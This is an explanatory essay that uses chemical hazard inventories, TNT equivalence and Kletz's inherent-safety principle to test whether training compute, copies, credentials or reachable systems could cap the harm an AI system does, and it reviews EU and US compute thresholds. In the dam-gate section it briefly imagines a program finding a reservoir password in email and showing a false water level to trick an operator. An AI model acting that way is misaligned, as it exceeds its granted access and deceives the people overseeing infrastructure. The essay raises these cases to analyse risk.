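# What could play the role of stored energy for an AI system? Candidate measures of its hazard inventory

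## Why does the amount of stored material cap the severity of an explosion?

A hazard inventory is the amount of dangerous material or energy at a site, such as the propane in a depot's tanks or the compressed gas in a pressure vessel. Safety engineers in the chemical industry track it because it limits the severity of an accident, meaning how much harm the accident does if it happens, as distinct from how likely it is. For example, a fire at a depot that holds ten tonnes of propane can burn at most ten tonnes. An inspector can establish that limit in advance by reading a gauge, without knowing which valve will fail or what will ignite the gas.

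A measure like tonnage would be useful for artificial intelligence (AI), because nobody can list beforehand all the ways a system may go wrong. The computation that went into a system, the number of copies running, the accounts it can open, the money it controls and the machines it can move could each serve as such a measure. To judge them, we need to understand how tonnage limits the severity of an explosion and what it leaves out.

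An explosion converts energy that the material already held into heat, pressure and motion. Because energy is conserved, the inventory sets an upper limit on the release, unlike quantities that merely rise with the danger. Old pipework, for example, may well make accidents more frequent, but its age does not limit how large a fire can be.

Propane burns with oxygen from the air outside the tank, but each kilogram can combine with only so much oxygen, so the amount of propane sets the limit however much air there is. The site boundary matters more. If a blast ruptures a tank next door, the neighbour's propane adds to the inventory, and a ceiling calculated for one site alone will be too low. The calculation has to include all the stored material that the accident can reach.

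### Converting fuel into TNT

Engineers often express the size of an explosion as the mass of TNT, a military explosive, that would produce the same blast. The conversion is

W = η M E / E_TNT

Here W is the equivalent mass of TNT, M is the mass of fuel, and E is the fuel's heat of combustion, the energy that one kilogram releases when it burns completely. E_TNT is the energy that one kilogram of TNT releases. The yield, η (eta), is the fraction of the fuel's energy that goes into the blast wave, so it lies between 0 and 1.

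A tank holding 10 tonnes of propane, at 46 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram, stores 460,000 MJ. Citizendium's *TNT equivalent* quotes the convention of the US standards institute NIST that a ton of TNT is exactly 4.184 gigajoules, or 4.184 MJ per kilogram. If all the propane's energy went into the blast (η = 1), the tank would equal about 110 tonnes of TNT. With an illustrative yield of 5%, it would equal about 5.5 tonnes. The ceiling is 20 times the more ordinary outcome, and the whole difference comes from η. The other 95% of the energy stays out of the blast because some of the fuel drifts away unburnt and some burns too slowly to build a pressure wave, producing a fireball that can also kill.

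The figure of 110 tonnes is slightly uncertain because handbooks use different values for the energy in a kilogram of TNT. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2009) uses 4,680 kilojoules, and the *CHEF Manual* (2020) from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, uses 4,600. With either value, the same propane is equivalent to about 100 tonnes of TNT.

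The yield is so low because a cloud of fuel and air in the open tends to burn as a flash fire. To produce a damaging pressure wave, the flame has to speed up, which it does when pipes and equipment make the gas turbulent or when walls and floors stop it from spreading freely. In a worked example from CCPS, a leak of 400 kilograms a second of isopropylamine, a flammable chemical, forms a cloud of 435,000 cubic metres, but the method counts only 30,000 of them, about 7%, towards the explosion. The cut-off allows for explosions becoming less efficient as clouds grow.

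Yields can be higher. *The TNT equivalence of an optimum propane–oxygen mixture* gives a blast equal to that of 1.95 times the propane's mass in TNT, for pressures up to one atmosphere above normal. Propane's heat content is about 11 times that of the same mass of TNT, so the yield η is roughly 18%. This figure is for propane mixed with oxygen in the best proportion, which a leak into open air would hardly achieve. At higher pressures the multiple depends strongly on the distance from the explosion, so η is not a fixed property of propane.

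EPA requires any plant owner who uses this kind of model for a worst-case analysis to assume that the entire quantity forms a cloud and detonates with a yield of 10%. For the 10-tonne tank this means about 11 tonnes of TNT, twice the illustrative figure and a tenth of the ceiling. The ceiling is certain because it doesn't depend on a judgement about what could plausibly happen, as the official worst case does, but it is far above most real explosions.

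The same unit also measures energy that doesn't come from burning. CCPS calculates that a 10-cubic-metre vessel of gas at about ten times atmospheric pressure holds 13,900 kilojoules, equivalent to 3 kilograms of TNT. An engineer can compare that vessel with the propane tank and see which deserves more attention.

### How far the blast reaches

Damage depends on distance as well as energy, and distance grows slowly. Lee and colleagues derive the rule, Hopkinson's scaling law, from geometry: the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its diameter. Two charges of the same explosive and the same shape, but of different size, therefore give the same blast intensity at distances proportional to the cube root of their energy or weight:

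R₂ / R₁ = (W₂ / W₁)^(1/3)

Doubling the mass multiplies the distance by the cube root of 2, about 1.26. To double the distance takes eight times the mass.

EPA builds the law into its formula for a vapour cloud explosion, the kind that follows when leaking fuel mixes with air and then ignites. For 50,000 pounds (about 23 tonnes) of propane the calculation runs

D = 0.0081 × [0.1 × 50,000 × (46,333 / 4,680)]^(1/3) = 0.3 miles

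The 0.1 is the mandatory yield, and the fraction in round brackets is the ratio E / E_TNT. D is the distance at which the blast still adds 1 pound per square inch (psi) to normal air pressure, enough to partially demolish houses and shatter windows. The formula gives the distances below for the 10-tonne tank at different yields.

| Share of energy entering the blast | Equivalent mass of TNT | Distance to 1 psi |
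|---|---|---|
| 100% (the ceiling) | 110 tonnes | about 790 m |
| 10% (EPA's worst case) | 11 tonnes | about 360 m |
| 5% | 5.5 tonnes | about 290 m |

A twentyfold difference in energy changes the damage distance by a factor of 2.7, so uncertainty about the yield matters much less when deciding where to put a school than when estimating the energy of the blast.

The amount of stored material caps the energy an explosion can release, but deaths also depend on how many people are nearby, which varies with the tank's location and the time of day. According to the damage scale in CCPS, a 15 psi blast causes severe injuries and some deaths, and a 30 psi blast kills almost everyone it hits directly. An analyst can map the areas where a blast would reach those pressures and count the people inside, but according to the manual such estimates are "extremely inaccurate", and predictions often fall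 well above or well below the effects of past accidents. The inventory is still useful because it sets the largest area worth mapping.

Weight also doesn't provide a common scale for different kinds of harm. In EPA's worked examples, 10,000 pounds of a mixture of ethylene and isobutane, both flammable gases, produces a 1 psi blast out to 0.2 miles. The same weight of ethylene oxide, which EPA treats as a poison, reaches its toxic limit 3.6 miles away over open country. Two other computer models put that second distance at 2.2 and 2.7 miles. The amount stored limits the harm from the poison too, because a tank cannot leak more than it contains, but TNT equivalents can't be used to compare that harm with the explosion's.

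### From physical limit to design rule

In 1974 a leak of cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, led to a vapour cloud explosion at a chemical works at Flixborough in England. In *Flixborough 50 Years On*, Murphy and Ackroyd have no doubt that the principal cause was the poor engineering of a bypass, but they say the consequences would have been much less severe with a smaller inventory of flammables.

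Trevor Kletz, a safety specialist at the chemical company ICI, turned this second point into a rule for designers in a 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", which he published as an article the next year. He wanted engineers to ask first whether a plant needed so much dangerous material, instead of accepting the hazard and adding alarms, valves and procedures to control it, as was usual. Ideally, a plant would use so little that it would hardly matter if everything leaked out. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, he explains how plants of the Flixborough type came to hold so much. Each pass through the reactor converted only a little of the raw material, so most of it had to be recirculated many times, and the plant had to contain all of this liquid, hot and under pressure.

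Kletz accepted that good design and operation can keep a large inventory under control where a plant really needs one, in a passage reprinted by Dennis Hendershot in CEP (2012), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. He complained that designers had given "no conscious thought to the size of the inventory" and had taken whatever the process called for.

Sandia National Laboratories (2012) describes, in slides for a safety course, how the company Dow applied the idea to a plant in Portugal that made phosgene, a highly toxic gas. One pipeline held 7,500 kilograms of liquid chlorine. Dow switched it to chlorine gas, which cut the amount in the pipe by 90%. The plant's largest single inventory fell from 50 tonnes to 1 tonne, and the investment returned 46%.

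According to the Sandia slides, replacing one large cylinder with many small ones makes the worst leak smaller but a leak more likely, because cylinders must be connected and disconnected more often. Replacing one large tank with two small ones also reduces the worst blast by less than half. By the cube-root law, a blast from half the mass still reaches 79% as far and covers 63% of the area. This is a smaller reduction than in the slides' example of a site choosing between the two options, where a supporter of the small tanks argues that the worst case would be half as serious. Even the smaller reduction assumes that the second tank survives the loss of the first.

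Regulators use inventory more crudely, through threshold quantities. A site that holds more than a set weight of a dangerous substance takes on extra legal duties. Under EPA's rules, a company with more than 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of a sufficiently flammable mixture may have to carry out a worst-case analysis, but it may hold a hundred times as much if it does the work. An official can apply the threshold before any accident with a weighbridge and a list of substances, without agreeing with the company about how an accident might begin. EPA defines the worst case as the largest release from the failure of a single vessel or process line, so a site with ten equal tanks analyses the loss of one tank rather than its full inventory.

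### The AI terms

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, called its weights. The developer sets the weights through a training process, which adjusts them repeatedly until the program does well on a great many examples. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this process uses, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The developer uses this compute before the model goes into service, and anyone who has the finished file of weights can copy it.

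On its own, a model only produces output, such as text. An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools and takes actions. It might read a customer's email, look up the order in a database and issue a refund, using the result of each step to choose the next. An instance is one running copy of a model or agent. Many instances can run from the same weights, so a company can serve thousands of customers at once with one model.

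A credential is a password, digital key or token that a computer system's owner issues and an agent presents to gain access. The system checks the credential and allows the actions the owner has authorized for it, such as reading one folder or moving money out of a company's bank account. The money is in the bank, and the agent holds only the means of transferring it.

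## Does software have anything like stored energy?

Tonnage limits the severity of an explosion because the energy that does the damage is already in the tank. Injury researchers have applied the same idea to accidents in general. In 1961 the experimental psychologist James J. Gibson argued that a living thing can be injured only through an exchange of energy, whether mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical. In this energy model of accidents, harm comes from an unwanted release of energy, and a fall, a burn and an electric shock differ only in the kind of energy that reaches the body.

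In *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy*, the physician William Haddon (1980) recalls arriving at nearly the same view three months later, without having read Gibson. He was looking for the factor without which a given kind of damage cannot occur, as malaria cannot occur without its parasite. An earlier writer had compared the loose board in a household accident to a germ. Haddon rejected the comparison because people can fall without a loose board but cannot break a leg without mechanical energy.

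He allowed some exceptions. Water, carbon monoxide and cyanide injure people by interfering with the body's own use of energy, so the hazard is an amount of a substance, which an inspector would measure in kilograms. Frostbite is harder to fit in because the harm comes from a lack of heat, so there is no stock of a harmful substance to weigh.

The harm from a release of energy depends on its speed as well as its size. *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage* (Runyan and Baker, 2009) summarises Haddon's account, in which energy damages the body when it arrives in quantities or at rates the body cannot withstand. Haddon's example is the astronaut, whose body takes on a huge amount of mechanical energy during launch but is unharmed because the acceleration is gradual enough. The amount of energy therefore limits how severe the injury can be but does not determine it.

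### Losses that energy doesn't measure

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson objected that the most common accident models all assume accidents come from an uncontrolled release of energy or interference with its normal flow. She wrote that societies were coming to depend on information systems, and that lost or incorrect information could lead to physical, scientific or financial losses.

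Some of these losses still involve a release of energy, triggered by wrong information. In 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, wanted to steer by a radio beacon called Rozo. The approach chart identified Rozo by the letter R, so a pilot typed R into the flight management system, the computer that helps to steer the aircraft. In that system R stood for a different beacon, near Bogotá. The aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed. The energy that destroyed it came from its own speed and height.

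Other losses have little to do with energy. The Mars Polar Lander was lost during its descent when its software misread noise from a sensor as a sign that the craft had reached the surface. Leveson notes that a spacecraft may take ten years and up to a billion dollars to build. A boulder of the same weight hitting Mars at the same speed would have released just as much energy without causing any loss. Energy use also doesn't reflect how much money a bank could lose in a mistaken transfer, since its computer uses practically the same amount of electricity to transfer ten dollars as to transfer ten million.

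In her slides for *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, Leveson defines an accident as any undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss. Losses include deaths, pollution, a damaged reputation, a delayed product launch and legal trouble. No physical unit measures all of these, so anyone who proposes a ceiling for software has to specify the kind of loss.

Her objection rules out joules as a general measure, but other inventories are still possible. If a program deletes the only copy of a database, the direct loss is at most the value of its records. Incorrect information is harder to inventory because using it doesn't use it up. Propane is gone once it burns, but a false reading of a river's level can mislead the operator of one dam and then the operators of every other dam that receives it.

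### What the program contributes

Leveson describes software as the design of a machine, separate from any physical machine that carries it out. A program cannot burn or burst. It outputs bits, which do physical damage only when a device acts on them. Typically, sensors measure the state of a plant, the program compares that state with the one its designers specified, and the computer sends a command to an actuator, such as a motor or valve, that turns the command into a physical change. The energy or value is in the controlled process, meaning whatever the software acts on, such as a plant, vehicle, network or account.

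Leveson, drawing on Kletz, describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the software should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, and the software did this. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, a relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the air.

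Every component worked as specified, including the software. The same program, responding to the same sensor, would have caused nothing worse than an alarm if the reactor had been empty. The severity depended on what was in the reactor and when the controls froze.

Moving a program to a different machine can have a similar effect. Engineers put guidance software that had worked safely on the Ariane 4 rocket into the larger Ariane 5, whose first flight ended in an explosion. A program's size therefore does not indicate how severe an accident could be. Software also has no natural limit to replace the conservation of energy. Leveson uses the phrase "curse of flexibility" to describe how computers freed designers from the physical constraints that used to keep machines simple, leaving no physical law to limit how complex a program can become.

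### A dam gate

Consider a reservoir that holds one cubic kilometre of water, with gates that a computer can open. The energy in the reservoir is

E = ρ V g h

Here ρ (rho) is the density of water, 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, and V is the volume, 10⁹ cubic metres. The acceleration due to gravity, g, is 9.81 metres per second squared, and h is the mean head, the average height through which the water can fall. With a mean head of 50 metres,

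E = 1,000 × 10⁹ × 9.81 × 50 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁴ joules

This is about 117 kilotons under the TNT convention, roughly a thousand times the upper limit for the 10-tonne propane tank, and the command that opens the gates may be only a few bytes long.

The computer that sends the command also stores energy, but very little. A laptop with a 60 watt-hour battery holds 216 kilojoules, equivalent to about 50 grams of TNT. The reservoir holds about two billion times as much. An inspector who examined the laptop, its battery and all its code would learn nothing about the size of the flood unless they also found out that the laptop could operate the gates.

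As with propane, the maximum release is far larger than the likely one. If the open gates let through 1,000 cubic metres a second, the reservoir would take more than 11 days to empty. If the staff closed the gates after an hour, 3.6 million cubic metres would have escaped, with energy equivalent to about 420 tonnes of TNT. This is less than half a percent of the inventory, though it could still drown people downstream. The TNT figure is a poor guide to how the two events would unfold, because an explosion leaves no time for anyone to intervene.

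### Could the route to the energy be the inventory?

Someone who accepts all of this could still reasonably argue that software may have an inventory, consisting of the things it needs to affect the controlled process. To open the gates, a copy of the program has to be running, and it may need a credential that the gate controller accepts. The gates also need motors that respond to commands, because no program can open a gate that moves only by hand crank. In a financial system, the program needs authority over an account with money in it. Copies, credentials, devices and money can all be counted.

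For physical energy the reply leads to a simple inequality:

energy released ≤ E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ

Each E is the energy stored in one process that the program can reach. Suppose a water company owns three reservoirs, of 1, 0.2 and 0.05 cubic kilometres, all with a mean head of 50 metres. If its software can operate only the gates of the 0.2 cubic kilometre reservoir, the ceiling is 23 kilotons, although all three reservoirs together store 147 kilotons. The company can lower the ceiling by disconnecting gates, much as Kletz wanted designers to lower it by keeping less material on site.

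The inequality also shows that counting connections isn't enough. One gate on the large reservoir matters more than ten on garden ponds, so a count of devices or credentials needs a second figure for what each one gives access to.

The list of reachable processes can also change, whereas a tank of propane has no comparable way of adding to its own energy. A program with access to the company's email might find the password for the large reservoir in a message. Using it would raise the ceiling from 23 to 141 kilotons in the middle of the event, with no new water. A program might also reach the gates through a person, by displaying a false water level that leads an operator to turn the crank. Leveson's point about incorrect information applies here, because a complete list would have to include everyone who acts on what the program displays.

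### Five tests for a hazard inventory

These difficulties suggest what a quantity must satisfy to work as tonnage does.

| Test | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Severity cannot exceed some function of the quantity. | A small amount should guarantee that the harm is limited. |
| Conservation | The system cannot increase the quantity during the event. | A figure from before the event has to remain valid until it ends. |
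| Location | The quantity belongs to an identifiable system. | A regulator needs to know whose total to count and whom to hold responsible. |
| Advance measurement | An outsider can measure the quantity beforehand. | People can take precautions only if they have the figure before the accident. |
| Comparability | Equal amounts mean similar danger in different systems. | One scale can then rank systems of different kinds. |

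The function in the first test need not be a simple proportion, as the cube-root law for blast distance shows.

A depot with 20 tonnes of TNT comes close to passing all five tests. The explosion can release at most about 84 gigajoules if it sets off nothing nearby, and counting the people within reach of the blast then gives an upper limit on deaths.

Conservation holds easily for the depot, because the explosion is over before a lorry could deliver more material. It holds slightly less well for a reservoir, because a river can refill it as it drains. If the river adds 100 cubic metres a second while the gates release 1,000, the inflow over 11 days is about a tenth of the original volume. An analyst can allow for this by adding the largest plausible inflow to the total.

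The depot's stock also has a definite location. Each crate is in one building at a time, and moving it to another depot leaves the first with less. An inspector can measure the total in advance by weighing the crates, although the owner could hide some of them.

Comparability is the property that holds least well. Twenty tonnes of TNT stored in the same arrangement produces the same blast at the same distance in any depot, and engineers can express other explosives as an equivalent mass of TNT. But this scale doesn't work for poisons or for water that takes days to escape.

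A quantity that fails the comparability test can still be useful within one kind of system, just as regulators set different threshold weights for different substances. Failing the ceiling test is more serious, because keeping the quantity low then doesn't guarantee a limit on the worst case, even if the quantity tends to rise with the danger.

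## Does training compute cap the harm a model can do?

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have already adopted one candidate measure, training compute, by putting extra duties on developers who exceed a set number of operations. EPA's threshold for flammable mixtures works in a similar way, but a pound of propane always holds the same energy, while an arithmetic operation has no fixed capacity for harm.

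### Counting the operations

Training compute is a total, unlike the speed of a computer, which is a number of operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can carry out 312 trillion FLOP a second. In a week of running at that speed, one chip carries out 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. For a whole training run,

training compute = number of chips × running time × speed of one chip × utilisation

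Chips run below their top speed in practice because they spend some of their time waiting for data. Utilisation is the share of top speed they reach. A developer would need about 4,100 A100s running at full speed for 90 days to carry out 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in European Union law, or about 10,300 at 40% utilisation.

A developer can also work from the design of the model. For the kind of model behind most chatbots,

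training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one. Processing a token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

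According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, EU rules accept either kind of estimate if it is accurate to within 30%. For the model just described, a 30% error gives a range from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵, which includes the legal threshold. A weighbridge is more accurate, but a 30% error is small compared with the many powers of ten between the smallest and largest models.

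Deciding which operations to count is harder. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) asks developers to include all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. If a developer uses one model to write 100 training examples for another and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the examples are publicly available. Compute used to test the finished model doesn't count, and neither does compute that helped only by teaching the staff something.

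The exclusion for what staff learn leaves out a lot. *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers. Developers use those experiments to find ways to get more from each operation.

### Where the law draws the line

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. Under *Article 51*, officials presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. According to Heim and Koessler, the developer's other duties include testing the model, reducing the risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the weights from theft.

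The legal test is capability, and training compute above the threshold only creates a presumption that a model meets it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, quotes the Commission describing training compute as an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

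The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can evaluate a model, require the developer to withdraw it from the market, and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A July law postponed other parts of the Act but did not delay the power to fine, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

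The 10²⁵ threshold dates from 2023, and the Commission can change it without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted the threshold raised to spare local firms. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months.

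US thresholds are ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force, required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses the same figure, as does New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore above the European threshold but below those in both state laws.

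### Why regulators like it

Heim and Koessler called training compute the most suitable measure available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. A developer can estimate it before training, when there is still time to prepare. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure from its own records without learning how the model works. A developer who cuts compute to stay below a threshold will usually end up with a weaker model, so even evasion partly serves the rule's purpose. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold mainly affects companies that can afford to comply.

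Training compute is linked to harm through scaling laws, the measured relationships between the compute used to train a model and the errors it makes. Errors fall predictably as compute rises, and models with fewer errors tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more damage in the wrong hands, and Heim and Koessler add that people will use them more widely and rely on them more, so a failure can do more harm.

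They recommended compute as an "initial filter", after which regulators would test the models it caught and base any restrictions on the results. They did not claim that a small model must be safe. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from late 2024, defends this two-stage system because of cost. Testing every new model for dangerous abilities would be expensive and mostly wasted, and start-ups would find it hardest to pay. The number of users would be a poor alternative to compute because nobody knows it until after release.

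I find this case for a filter convincing. A filter is useful if most dangerous models lie above the line, since catching a harmless one only leads to an unnecessary evaluation. But a ceiling fails if even one dangerous model lies below the line, and Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks.

### The comparison with uranium

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) come closer to a claim about severity in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They write that compute largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the quantity of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium whose atoms split) influences the yield of a nuclear weapon. As evidence, they cite a correlation of over 95% between compute and performance on standard benchmarks, and scaling laws that have held as compute grew by a factor of 10¹⁵.

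Even a correlation this high leaves room for individual models to do much better than their compute suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation coefficient is 0.95 and one standard deviation in compute across the models is a factor of 100. A model that scores one residual standard deviation above the trend line then does as well as a typical model with about 4.5 times the compute. At two standard deviations, the factor is about 20. Any correlation short of 100% leaves some models above the line, so compute doesn't cap a model's performance the way heat of combustion caps the energy a tank of propane can release.

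The policies that Hendrycks and colleagues draw from the comparison don't require training compute to cap harm. They want governments to keep advanced chips away from terrorists, which helps if groups with fewer chips usually end up with weaker systems. They also want developers to guard their models' weights, because someone who steals the weights doesn't need to train anything.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) develop the nuclear comparison further in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Miners produce uranium ore, and enrichment plants turn it into material for reactors or bombs. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models. Both processes are slow, expensive and open to monitoring. Inspectors have kept accounts of uranium for decades, and Sastry and colleagues suggest governments could keep similar accounts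 of chips.

The parallel between chips and enriched uranium is inexact, because a chip is where the processing happens. A chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre is like an enrichment plant. If so, training compute corresponds to the work the centrifuges have done, and the trained model corresponds to the enriched uranium.

A bomb uses up its enriched uranium, whereas a trained model can be used again. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, of which roughly one kilogram split. Splitting all of it would have released dozens of times more energy, which set an upper limit on the explosion. None of the uranium could be reused, so a second bomb needed another 64 kilograms, and the stock of uranium also limited the number of bombs.

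Training produces a file that can be copied without repeating the training, and answering a billion questions does not use the model up. A developer who spends 10²⁶ FLOP on training can run one copy or a million without using any more training compute, though the number that can run at once is limited by the available chips.

Copying also makes it unclear whose inventory should include the training compute. If a developer publishes the weights of a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, a person who downloads them has that model but may have done no training. Counting the 10²⁶ FLOP for every user would give an absurdly large total, while counting it only for the developer would put the downloader's inventory at zero.

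Sastry and colleagues regard released weights as a significant limit of the nuclear analogy. Several countries and groups have obtained information about nuclear weapon design but failed to build a weapon because they lacked the material. Someone with a model's weights already has what the training compute produced, and needs only moderate machine learning skill to use it. Epoch AI's 2025 review estimates that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available without restrictions in less than a year.

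### More capability from less compute

A ceiling could still apply to a single copy if a given amount of training compute limited how capable the model could be. The strongest evidence against this comes from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, both released in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 was probably the first in the series to use less training compute than its predecessor, yet it did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Each earlier generation had used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before. At that rate, GPT-5 would have used about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

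The explanation lies in how developers divide compute between two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. In post-training, the developer refines it with narrower exercises and feedback. Until recently, developers used about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make extra post-training worthwhile, by training models to reason through a problem in many steps before answering.

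Epoch AI estimates that these methods cut the pre-training needed for a given level of performance by about a factor of ten. In its example, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training, which lowers the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI describes the exact numbers as uncertain, and only their developer knows the true figures for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

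GPT-5 shows that a limit drawn from experience with one generation of methods can fail within months. Someone who had assumed that no model with less compute than GPT-4.5 could outperform it would have been wrong by August 2025. This doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering. Epoch AI thought OpenAI chose a smaller model because the new methods were hard to apply at full scale in the time available, and expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

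In a separate article with policy writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI gives three reasons why compute has become a worse guide to capability. One is that some kinds of training improve capability far more per operation than others. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason, scored 77% on a set of very hard science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% against 50% on difficult competition mathematics. Epoch AI believes that o1 was built on GPT-4o with extra training that probably used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training, although OpenAI has not published the details. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer.

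R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a case with firmer numbers. It scored 10% on the 2024 edition of a demanding American school mathematics competition at the start of its reasoning training, and 71% after 8,000 training steps. This training used about a fifth as much compute as the pre-training.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because later training usually added only about 1%. That was reasonable in 2024, but Epoch AI reports that compute for reasoning training then grew about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- or fivefold a year. At tenfold every four months, a training stage that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would overtake it in about ten months. Epoch AI did not expect that pace to last much beyond a year.

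Another of its objections concerns compute that goes into other models. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. According to Epoch AI, regulators typically count only the student's training, though the Commission's rule about private training examples does include some of the teacher's work. Adding the teacher's own training would count the same compute again for each of any number of students, whereas a kilogram of propane can be in only one tank.

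The last objection is that a model's capabilities depend on what happens after training. Epoch AI's example is Claude Code, a product that gives Anthropic's Claude models access to programming tools and makes them much better at software work without any more training. The owner can also let a model spend more compute on each problem, which researchers call inference-time scaling. The simplest version is to try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

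P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1%, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success is 63% over 100 attempts and 95% over 300, with no additional training compute. Repeated attempts help only if the system or a person can recognise a right answer and wrong answers have little consequence, as when a program guesses passwords for a login.

There may still be a true maximum for what any method could achieve with 10²⁵ operations, but nobody knows what it is, so we can't use it to guarantee a limit on harm. Similarly, an engineer who knows the mass of fuel in a tank but not the type of fuel can't calculate how much energy it stores.

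### How quickly a threshold loses its meaning

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. If they cut the requirement by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs C₀ today will need

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

after t years. For a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP at the start, the American threshold, the results are as follows.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Needed after 1 year | Needed after 2 years | Time to fall below 10²⁵ |
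|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | about 25 months |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | about 15 months |

Within two years at the faster rate, a developer could reproduce a model that once triggered all of these laws, using too little compute to meet any of their thresholds. The Commission could still act because of the model's capabilities.

Both rates are rough assumptions that depend on which benchmark defines "the same capability" and which operations are counted. Progress also comes in jumps. Epoch AI's tenfold saving came from one family of techniques in about a year, faster than either rate in the table, but Epoch based the figure on limited data and says it varies with the benchmark. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training are worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. After two years, the capability would still need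 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if g were only 2, but 10²⁴ if g were 10, so the plausible answers differ by a factor of 25.

Better methods also help the developers who use the most compute. If methods improve 3× a year, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP two years from now will match a run of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. The largest models become more capable while older capabilities take less compute to reach.

A regulator who wanted the threshold to keep marking the same capability would have to lower it every year. Heim and Koessler say it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it, because a lower threshold would cover more small companies, and models near the threshold may prove harmless. France and Germany pushed to raise it. EPA doesn't have this problem with propane, because 10,000 pounds of it holds as much energy now as when the rule was written.

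### Would measured capability work better?

If compute matters only as a proxy for what a model can do, regulators could measure the model's capabilities directly. Heim and Koessler agree that capability is a better proxy for risk than compute, but say it is much harder to measure. A developer can report compute before training starts, while testers need a finished model, which the company may already be using internally.

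General capability scores combine results from many tests. Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and in November 2026 it changed the index's statistical method to estimate uncertainty better. It also tested six models on real tasks from its own work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of them, including the two that top the index, met the standard it expects of an employee. A high score is therefore an uncertain guide even to useful work, and the index has no scale for converting points into deaths or dollars.

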